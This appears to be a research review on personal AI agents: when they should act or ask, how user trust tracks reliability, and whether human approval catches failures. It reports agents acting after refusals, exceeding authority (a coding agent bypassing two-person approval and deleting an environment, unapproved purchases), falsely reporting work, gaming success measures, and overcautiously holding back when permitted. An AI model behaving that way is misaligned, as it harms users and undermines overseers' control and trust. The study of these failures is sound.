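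Chen and colleagues also sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures by cause. The published percentages correspond to 20 failures: 12 unwarranted interventions, four missed opportunities, three problems operating the phone and one action after a refusal. In a typical unwarranted intervention, an agent opened a shopping app and started browsing although nothing suggested that the user wanted to buy anything. Ignoring a refusal was rare for this model, but it is the most troubling of the four kinds of failure because asking protects the user only if the agent accepts the answer.

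Nathani and colleagues built an agent that cannot act on a need it notices until the user agrees. While it observes the user, its tools are read-only, and it can only wait or send a proposal. It gets the tools to carry out the task if the user accepts, and goes back to observing if the user refuses. Its developers can therefore enforce the need for permission without relying on the model's judgement.

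Researchers tested seven models on 143 tasks, with GPT-5-mini playing a user who moves through a phone's screens while the agent watches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash completed about 42 per cent of the tasks. Claude made proposals in 12.8 per cent of its turns, and the user accepted 78.2 per cent of them. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals, and the user accepted 70.2 per cent. Claude succeeded in all four attempts at only 18.2 per cent of the tasks, so a user would find it hard to predict whether it would complete a given task.

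Some proposals came too early because the agent had read more than the user. When a new email arrived, the user saw a short notification, while the agent could see the full text. If the agent immediately suggested a meeting, the user often ignored the suggestion and opened the email first. This happened with 17.8 per cent of Claude's proposals and 23.4 per cent of GPT-5's. The agent could have waited until the user had read the message.

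The drawback of this design is that the user must approve every task, even adding soap to a shopping list. This design gives the user bounded delegation with less planning. For full delegation, the user would have to approve some kinds of task in advance.

### Timing and trust over several days

Most of these tests examine a single decision, but a personal agent's earlier behaviour affects how people react to its next offer. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to study this over seven to ten simulated days. It has ten scenarios, each with three versions of the user who differ in how much they let the agent do. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and different agent software.

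The evaluation scored the quality of the agent's work separately from its timing and from trust. To test timing, it gave the agent two competing tasks, only one of which could wait. For example, a shopper buying a monitor has 20 minutes to spare before orders close at noon. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, but the shopper can add the warranty later. The agent passes if it deals with the purchase and explicitly postpones the warranty.

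Claude Opus 5 passed 51.7 per cent of the time, and every other model averaged below 20 per cent. An agent that picks the right task still fails if it doesn't mention the other one. Across all combinations, agents picked the urgent task 44.3 per cent of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 10.8 per cent.

To measure trust, the researchers checked whether the agent went as far as the user wanted, for instance by asking first or going ahead. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's wishes in 52.4 per cent of tasks. In many of the mismatches, the agent did too little. When the user had told agents to go ahead, they ended the task without a valid attempt to act 77.21 per cent of the time on average, and even Opus 5 did so 45.96 per cent of the time. The average includes some very small models, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some of these failures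 may reflect a lack of ability.

This result is consistent with *HALO*, where most responses were alerts and only 16 per cent were executed actions. Current agents seem to speak up too early and to hold back when they have permission to act. Making them generally bolder or more cautious would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

AI judges also rated the agents on five aspects of trust and largely overlooked these mismatches. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence. To see whether people would overlook the mismatches too, Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read 14 scenarios and imagine being the user.

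In some of the scenarios, the agent could help at once or work while the user slept. One user was finishing a job application with a limited AI allowance, and immediate help with a different document would have used up too much of it. Participants accepted the immediate help in only 26.7 per cent of cases, although it was correct. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8 per cent, although they would have to correct it in the morning. The drawback of immediate help would explain some preference for waiting, but 64.4 per cent of answers still favoured overnight work when immediate help required only a ten-minute review and didn't threaten a deadline. When work isn't urgent, an agent can therefore prepare something and mention it later, as a fourth option besides doing nothing, offering or acting.

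Participants also followed four agents through a simulated week. One user, who was learning a language, had told the agent always to ask before adding review sessions to the calendar. The agent asked on the second day, but on the fourth it added a suitable session without asking. All the agents' work was correct, but trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following the user's wishes. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent started following them again. In one sequence with a single lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate.

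Asking too often also damaged trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice after the user had told it not to. But participants minded unauthorised actions more than needless requests for approval. In 68.3 per cent of comparisons where the user required approval, participants preferred an agent that asked but left out a detail to one that left nothing out but didn't ask. When the user had fully delegated the task, only 15.0 per cent of choices favoured an agent that acted without asking but left out a detail over one that left nothing out but needlessly asked for approval.

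The participants were few, knew AI well and were reading about other people's errands, so the exact sizes of the changes in trust are uncertain. But the larger loss of trust when an agent acted without permission fits the thresholds in the dinner example, where an unwanted booking is much worse than an unwanted offer.

### Remembering how someone wants to be interrupted

An agent has to remember such wishes to respect them for months. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four simulated users over 99 sessions, representing four months of work and personal life. Each user has 14 preferences about how the agent should behave, including when it may make contact, when it may act alone and how it should ask for missing information. The researchers based the users on television characters and changed their names so that models could not rely on knowing the shows.

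The users reveal these preferences only through their reactions, such as complaining about a needless confirmation. About a third of the preferences differ between work and personal life, so a user might let the agent send messages to colleagues but not to family. Each user changes five preferences during the four months, typically after an action by the agent has an unwelcome consequence.

Three memory systems that search for relevant past exchanges did no better at choosing the right behaviour than an agent with no memory. A fourth, which kept notes in files, did better but applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as a rule about work in personal matters. Even when the agent was given the correct preference, it often defaulted to its usual behaviour.

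These results look worse than those of *PrefIx*, but *PrefIx* gave the models the relevant past conversation. In the longer test, the agent had to find the evidence in months of exchanges, decide whether it applied to the present situation and check that it was still current.

Users can state a rule once, and a product can store it in its permission settings, as OpenAI's Custom Rules do, so that the agent does not have to infer it from old complaints. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) lists other controls that researchers could develop, including adjustable levels of proactivity, "interruption budgets" and explanations of why the agent is stepping in now. An agent limited to three unrequested messages a day, for example, would have to save them for the needs that mattered most. The report does not test these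 ideas, but a fixed limit on messages would work even if the agent forgot the user's earlier complaints.

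## Whether trust follows reliability

Permission settings let users decide what an agent may do alone, but users have to choose those settings well. Wheeler and colleagues found in their survey that people who trust an agent more want to hand it more work. Users will therefore delegate the right errands only if they trust the agent most where it is most reliable, which participants in several recent experiments did not do.

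### Competence, honest reporting and loyalty

A diner who trusts an agent with a booking may believe that it is competent to find a suitable table, honest enough to say so if it had to move dinner to nine o'clock, and loyal enough to choose the restaurant for the diner's sake rather than for a commission. An agent can deserve one of these kinds of trust without deserving the others.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) uses a similar division from a 1995 model of trust by Roger Mayer and colleagues, which separates ability, benevolence and integrity. This division helps explain how someone can be pleased with an agent's work and still object to what the agent did without permission.

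Users also get different feedback on each kind of trust. The diner learns about the table on arrival, but can detect a false report only by comparing it with what happened. The diner may never hear about a commission. Most of the evidence so far concerns competence or comes from general ratings of trust, which could mix all three kinds.

### Plausible plans that were wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Its plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

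The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could only watch, another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and a fourth could do both. The table shows results for the group that only watched. The trust figures follow from the published calibration scores, which count the people who trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
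|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

In the study by He and colleagues, on average 86 per cent of people trusted the flawed plans and 87 per cent trusted the correct ones. Their trust barely distinguished good plans from bad, which Lee and See would call low resolution. The researchers think the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing even when they were wrong.

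Some mismatches in the table were not the participants' fault. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so the people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome, although they count as wrong in the calibration score.

The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. About half the group trusted the result even after watching this happen.

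He and colleagues also asked all participants about the developers' intentions, which comes close to asking about loyalty. The average rating was 3.61 out of 5, slightly above the 3.49 for the agent's competence. Yet nothing in the six tasks could have revealed what the developers intended. People who were more trusting in general gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52), so the ratings probably reflected attitudes participants already had.

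### What involving the user changed

Editing the plan did not help people judge it. The average calibration score for plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. For the alarm, calibration was 0.80 and 0.90 in the two groups that could edit, compared with 0.94 and 0.97 in the two that could not. This was probably in part because some people who could edit introduced errors into a correct plan and then trusted it.

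Editing improved the currency plan a little, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But editing made the three plans that were already correct worse on average. Controlling individual actions helped more with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and control individual actions got 56 per cent of results right, compared with 54 per cent for people who only watched.

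Involvement also increased people's mental effort and made them less confident in the agent's work, without making them better at telling good work from bad.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But the finding that people judged a plan by how orderly it looked may well still apply, since newer models also write orderly plans.

### How success on one task raises trust in another

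People rarely have much evidence about how well an agent does each kind of errand, so they judge it by what they have seen it do on other kinds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave people three tasks with the same AI partner and controlled how accurate it was on each. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher after one task, their estimate at the start of the next, unrelated task was about 3 to 4 points higher.

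Suppose an agent books the right restaurant 95 per cent of the time but chooses a suitable present only 60 per cent of the time, and its user begins by expecting 60 per cent success at everything. If good bookings raise the user's estimate for restaurants to 95 per cent, carry-over at the measured rate would raise the estimate for presents to between 70 and 74 per cent. The user would then be more likely to let the agent buy a present unchecked, even though it has become no better at choosing them.

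Some carry-over of trust is sensible, because an agent that does one job well is often good at similar jobs. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), which reports an experiment on household robots, suggests that people take similarity into account. After 32 people had watched a robot do one task, their trust in it for similar tasks differed from their trust for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points. For a different category of task, the difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot still changed people's trust in it for the other category, but by less.

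People can misjudge an agent's reliability because tasks that look similar to them may demand different things of the agent. Ning and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was much better at operating a phone than at asking for missing details. Someone who watched it fill in booking forms quickly and correctly could easily conclude that it also knew how many guests were coming.

Carry-over can also reduce trust. Biswas and colleagues cite research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. A user whose agent buys a bad present might therefore start checking restaurant bookings unnecessarily.

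### Regret after a successful errand

Trust can also fall when the agent does competent work. Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it on several five-point scales.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
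| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task for which the students' wish to be asked exceeded their trust in the agent. Their wish to be asked was significantly stronger than for any other task, and their trust was significantly lower than for any task except the schedule. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought it was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which a person accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without explicit approval.

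They attribute the reaction to an action that someone else could see and that could not be undone. Students were comfortable when the agent checked a graded assignment, so high stakes alone did not produce the reaction. But in that task the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before submitting.

The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so doubts about the agent's competence may explain some of the lost trust. All students did the tasks in the same order. The researchers identified regret from written comments instead of measuring it on a scale. The professor's address was a test account, which might have made the students less cautious than they would be in real life.

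The students had also asked for the email to be sent. One acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. People may therefore feel that they have authorised a task but not its last step, and an agent that follows the request literally can lose their trust. It also matters whether the agent tells people what it has done. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file on the computer, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned the file. The schedule itself was useful, so that complaint was about honest reporting.

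### Trust in an agent with private information

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, studied an agent that spoke for its user in a group chat, either at a work meeting or with relatives planning a trip. The other members of the chat were simulated, but each of the 450 American participants supplied real personal information, including facts they did not want the others to know.

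The experiment had nine groups of 50, one for each combination of three levels of autonomy and three levels of personalisation. The agent asked for approval before every message, only when a detector found sensitive information, or never. It could see everything the user had supplied, only the non-sensitive part, or nothing.

Withholding the sensitive facts from the agent, rather than giving it full access, lowered privacy concern (regression coefficient −1.39) and raised trust (0.88) and willingness to use the agent (1.10). People were right to react this way, because every participant whose agent had full access saw it include at least one sensitive item in a message.

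Asking for approval only of risky messages reduced privacy concern (−0.79) and raised trust (0.49) compared with asking about every message, but it had no significant main effect on willingness to use the agent. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from constant approval on any of the three measures. People also felt more in control when the agent asked selectively, even though approving every message gave them more opportunities to stop a leak. This feeling seems to be part of why selective approval raised trust.

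Zhang and colleagues also report that selective approval helped people recognise leaks. Of those whose agents had full access, 68 per cent (34 of 50) correctly identified a leak under selective approval, compared with 62 per cent (31 of 50) under constant approval and 58 per cent (29 of 50) under full autonomy. The difference of three people between selective and constant approval could easily be chance.

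The detector, which used GPT-4o, rarely raised a false alarm but missed about 16 per cent of the sensitive disclosures. A user who feels in control because the agent asks about risky messages might not think to look for the ones it missed. But people who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust (−0.58).

### When an agent asks questions or sounds friendly

An agent's manner can affect how closely people check its work. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds, an apartment or a restaurant for a group. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves. The assistant would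 then recommend a lock they could install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where people later said they had noticed the problem | 50% | 40% |

Being asked made people accept 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and 13 points more of the faulty ones, so they did not get better at telling the two apart. The overall drop in noticing was not statistically significant.

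The evidence was clearer among people who had answered the assistant's questions. In written requests, they described the fault 23 per cent of the time when it lay in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 37 per cent when it lay elsewhere. Discussing installation may have made that part of the decision feel settled, or people may have read the answer less critically because they saw their own preference in it. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

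Ratings of trust in the assistant did not change significantly, even though people relied on its answers more. A company that monitored only its users' stated trust in an agent would have missed this increase in reliance. People's accounts of their own habits were also a poor guide to their behavior, as 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

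In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. One version of the chatbot was neutral, and the friendly one used emojis, called each question "amazing" and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

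The friendly version doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (a log-odds coefficient of 0.72, p = 0.030). It did not significantly change how often they checked or how many questions they got right. The coefficient for agreeing with correct answers was similar, at 0.66, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Friendliness may therefore make people more likely to agree in general, rather than making mistakes harder to notice.

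The chatbot answered questions and had no power to act. A cheerful booking agent might have a similar effect, but its user would be checking whether a choice suited their own needs, and a web search helps less with that.

### Trusting too little

People can also avoid a system that would serve them better than their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a person. They later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output. As He and colleagues note, this gave designers a reason to offer users control, although participants in their own study often used that control in ways that made good plans worse.

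Yazan and colleagues found both too much doubt and too much trust in one experiment. When the chatbot was right, an increase of one standard deviation in how difficult people thought a question was for it cut their odds of answering correctly by about 79 per cent. When the chatbot was wrong, the same increase multiplied those odds by about 2.5.

People who trusted chatbots more in general did better when the one they were using was right and worse when it was wrong. Making users more trusting or more sceptical of all chatbots would therefore replace some errors with others.

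People who trust an agent too little mostly lose time, such as a minute or two rereading a correct restaurant booking. They can also lose money, since someone who won't let an agent compare energy tariffs may overpay for years. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants also delegated too little. But under-reliance is hard to identify in everyday errands, because a person who rejects an agent's good restaurant suggestion may want a different one.

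### Do the proposed remedies work?

An obvious remedy is to tell users how reliable the agent is at the job in hand. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes sorting requests into 30 types and showing how each model performs on each type. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A model's score for a type of task is

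*w* = comparisons it won ÷ comparisons it took part in

A high share of tied comparisons is a warning sign that leads the system to ask a clarifying question or have a second model check the work.

Gu tested whether the type of task helps predict which model people will prefer. Including the task type raised accuracy only from 54.1 to 54.8 per cent. No users saw the task-type cues, so their effect on trust is unknown.

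Even an accurate score of this kind would measure the wrong thing for delegation. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons on travel scores 0.6, but both answers may have been good each time, or both bad. A user deciding whether to let an agent book a hotel needs to know how often its bookings turn out right, preferably for people with similar needs.

Another approach, known as cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer. A shopping agent could ask its user to name the requirements that matter before showing its choice. Zheng and colleagues report that such prompts reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments but that people rated them less favourably. They suggest prompting people to return to their original requirements after clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

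The benefit of a prompt also has to exceed the value of the time it takes. Suppose an agent is wrong one time in 20, and a 30-second prompt raises the chance of catching a mistake by 10 percentage points. For someone who values their time at £12 an hour, the prompt costs 10p, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than £20. A prompt would therefore be justified for a hotel booking but rarely for groceries.

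Explanations are a less promising remedy. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. They also cite evidence that showing sources helped people reject wrong answers, but in their own experiment people opened a source for fewer than half of the answers.

Of the remedies tested on agents, asking for approval only when there is a risk has the best direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured higher trust and lower concern with fewer interruptions. But higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated, and the evidence that people recognised more leaks is weak. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acted. A preview would probably have prevented their regret about the email, but *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that people might still approve a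 preview with a mistake in it.

### Trust over months of use

The longest of the sessions with AI assistants and agents lasted about 45 minutes. In that time, people can react to a new system, but they can't develop a routine, forget a bad experience or stop reading its reports. Researchers also have to make the systems err far more often than they would in actual use. Half of the chatbot's answers in the friendliness experiment were wrong, as were two thirds of the answers in *Is That Clear?*.

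Trust is much harder to calibrate when mistakes are rare. An agent that fails one time in 20 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 60 bookings in a row without a mistake. After 60 perfect bookings, a user can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. At one booking a week, 60 bookings take more than a year, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime. The user would also need a separate record for other tasks, such as buying presents, and would have to notice every failure.

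Experience with automated assistants might not help people judge an agent as much as one would expect. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants with more of this experience trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging its results (a correlation of −0.20 with calibrated trust in the execution). In the friendliness experiment, however, people who knew more about chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

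People's checking habits may also be hard to change. Of Yazan and colleagues' 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI sources for all six questions and 63 for none. If people behave the same way with agents, those who never check an agent's work will learn only about mistakes that become obvious on their own.

In a longer study, researchers could spend six months following people who use an agent for their own errands, ask how much they trust it with each kind of errand, and have someone independently check a sample of its work. The results could show whether trust moves towards the agent's actual record, and whether delegation regret fades as people get used to what the agent does.

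## Failures in use, and whether human approval catches them

No one has yet followed people through months of delegation, so the fullest record of how agents let their users down comes from complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. They excluded outages and cases where the agent wasn't able to do the job. For example, if an agent couldn't fix a program but reported that it had, only the false report counted as a delegation failure.

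The researchers listed the kinds of failure they found in 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups. A model then labelled the whole collection and found failures in 4,367 posts. About a third of those posts described more than one kind, for a total of 6,623 failures.

| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does | Example from a post |
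|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops early | Consulted a language model 50 times for items that a simple lookup could have handled |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction, makes a poor plan or departs from an agreed one | Planned a new email service when one already existed |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | Said it couldn't send email, although it had access to Gmail |
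| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Goes beyond its authority, or asks when told to proceed | Rewrote a document when the user wanted only advice |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters, gives in too easily or sounds too certain | Agreed eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people who shouldn't have it | Gave out other customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Satisfies a measure of success without doing the job | Marked support requests as resolved before the customers agreed |

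Many of these failures could easily happen with a household errand. A booking agent might get approval for a table at 7.30 and then book one at nine, or report a reservation that the restaurant never received. The group on autonomy boundaries also includes taking consequential steps without asking, which made up 4.2 per cent of all failures, and asking needlessly, which made up 1.2 per cent.

### Why the Reddit counts are not failure rates

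The posts don't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate from them how often agents fail. People are also more likely to write about a failure that is strange, damaging or infuriating. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 95 per cent of the labelling model's labels were right, but the model had found only about two thirds of the failures.

The collection also leans heavily towards programming. Several of the communities are for users of coding tools, and when Mittal and colleagues looked for similar groups on writing or administrative work, they found only small, mostly inactive ones. Programmers often complain of agents that run all night on a broken program, but an agent that orders groceries has less opportunity to fail in this way.

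The researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegated to agents. Each person read scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and, for each, said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category.

Their answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with the Reddit ranking. For example, excessive flattery and bypassing a security control each made up 1.3 per cent of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of 16 people in the survey had experienced the flattery and only five of 17 had experienced the security failure. People's unaided memories were no better a guide to what they had experienced. When asked at the start to describe a time an agent had let them down, only about half gave a specific delegation failure, and nobody mentioned flattery.

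The survey gives a rough idea of which failures are common among heavy users, many of them software engineers or researchers, but it doesn't show how often a given task goes wrong. The Reddit posts are more useful as a catalogue of possible failures.

### Serious failures are harder to notice

People tended to expect more trouble noticing the failures they judged more serious. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between severity and expected ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing a security control averaged 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and exposing information averaged 4.14. Reporting work the agent hadn't done and taking a consequential step without asking were also rated both serious and hard to spot. Asking for needless permission, which is easy to notice, averaged only 1.93 for severity.

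This is a problem for anyone who relies on approval, because a person can't reject a failure they don't notice. But the ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and Mittal and colleagues did not test whether people would miss these failures in practice. People may also have rated a failure as more serious because the scenario made it sound hidden.

People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Familiarity may explain part of this, and so may the fact that people can report only the failures they noticed. Someone whose agent passed their address to a third party without their knowledge would have ticked "not experienced", so the survey probably undercounts the failures that matter most.

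After a failure, people's most common long-term fix was to give the agent better instructions (36 per cent of fixes). Others restricted the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, began reading every change it made instead of trusting its summary. Better instructions take the least effort, but the second most common complaint on Reddit, after agents that kept running without making progress, was that agents ignored explicit instructions.

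### An unwanted dozen eggs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used public databases of AI incidents instead of complaints. They sorted 695 incidents into 12 types of failure. The system took the lead in 242 incidents, and in the rest, many of which involved chatbots, a person took part at each step. The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, so they can't show how often systems fail either.

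A journalist asked Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, the kind of errand that companies now want people to delegate. Operator bought a dozen "all on its own", as he put it, through the delivery service Instacart, and charged his card about $31 instead of listing the options.

A chatbot that recommended the expensive eggs would have done no harm, because he could have ignored it. The agent cost him money because it had access to his card and could pay without his approval. A better model might have chosen cheaper eggs and still bought them without permission. Wang and colleagues argue from cases like this that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent, as well as on the model inside it.

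### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Some failures develop too slowly to show up in a single task. Wang and colleagues identify three kinds: the agent's behaviour drifts from what the user wants, its authority extends beyond the purpose it was granted for, and the user comes to depend too much on the agent.

Their main example of stretched authority comes from Amazon. In December 2025 an engineer assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but this access let the agent bypass that rule. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

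The same failure could happen at home. Suppose someone gives an agent their card details in January so that it can pay restaurant deposits. In June, while planning a weekend away, the agent uses the card to pay for a hotel. It doesn't ask for approval because the software still records it as having permission to use the card. A permission that expires, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 rules, would make the agent ask again.

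An agent can drift through many small concessions. When Anthropic had a Claude agent run an office vending business, customers talked it into discounts and free goods over three weeks, until it had cut its prices to zero and the business went broke. No single discount would have alarmed a supervisor much.

Dependence affects the supervisor directly. Wang and colleagues include the case of a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months and praised it in videos. On his last journey, the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Driving is far more dangerous than ordering groceries, but anyone who supervises a system that nearly always works can come to depend on it in the same way. However, only five of the 54 incidents of dependence involved a highly autonomous system, and most of the others concerned emotional attachment to chatbots.

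### How often people say yes

Human approval is the usual safeguard against such failures, and the best evidence on how people use it comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users approved 93 per cent of the coding agent's requests. Anthropic later reported a slightly higher rate.

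A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 2 per cent of an agent's requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 98 per cent. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to give them one they should reject.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

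The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured. A careless approval in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also be partly because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. But even if the figure for people's own projects were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

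A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a whole class of commands.

People also hand over more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* drew on millions of interactions with its models. New users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, an online summary of the research.

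But the summary also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version. It is less useful for email, because the message has already gone by the time the user interrupts. People who stay for 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent has served well, so experience may not be the only reason they trust it with more.

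### A month of approvals

Suppose a personal agent asks for 200 approvals a month and 2 per cent of its requests are wrong, which makes four errors. The user checks one request in four carefully and approves the rest at a glance. A careful check catches 80 per cent of errors. The number the user catches is, on average,

4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8

The user approves the other 3.2 errors. These numbers are illustrative, but catching one error in five is a little better than the testers did with dangerous commands. At the testers' average rate, the user would catch about one error every two months.

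This user would catch many more errors by checking more requests carefully than by judging each one better. Even if every careful check were perfect, the user would catch only one error a month. Checking all 200 requests at the original standard would catch 3.2, but the extra 150 checks would take another 75 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Weak approval can still be worth having when errors are costly. If each error cost £60, catching 0.8 errors a month would save £48 in return for 25 minutes of careful checking.

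The calculation assumes the user checks requests at random. A sensible person would check a £60 deposit before a £4 grocery substitution, and would save more money with the same 50 checks. But this works only if serious errors stand out, and an acceptance sent to the wrong relative looks like any other message.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", so approval is likely to get weaker the longer people do it.

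Their argument starts with the user, who wants to get a job done but must also judge each of the agent's steps, foresee its consequences and keep track of the plan. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People under that load fall back on shortcuts. They accept a suggestion because it came from a machine, or because they saw it before forming a view of their own.

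People who leave a task to a machine also get less practice at it. The more the machine does, the less prepared they are to take over when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add a step specific to AI, in which developers may use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simple summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make careful review even rarer.

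The early steps are well supported. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that people trusted flawed plans about as much as correct ones, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The evidence for lost skill is much weaker for errands, and lost skill doesn't explain Anthropic's result, because people don't forget how to recognise a dangerous command within one session. Boredom and habit are more likely causes, and a rest or fewer requests might fix them. The training loop is a reasonable warning, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it.

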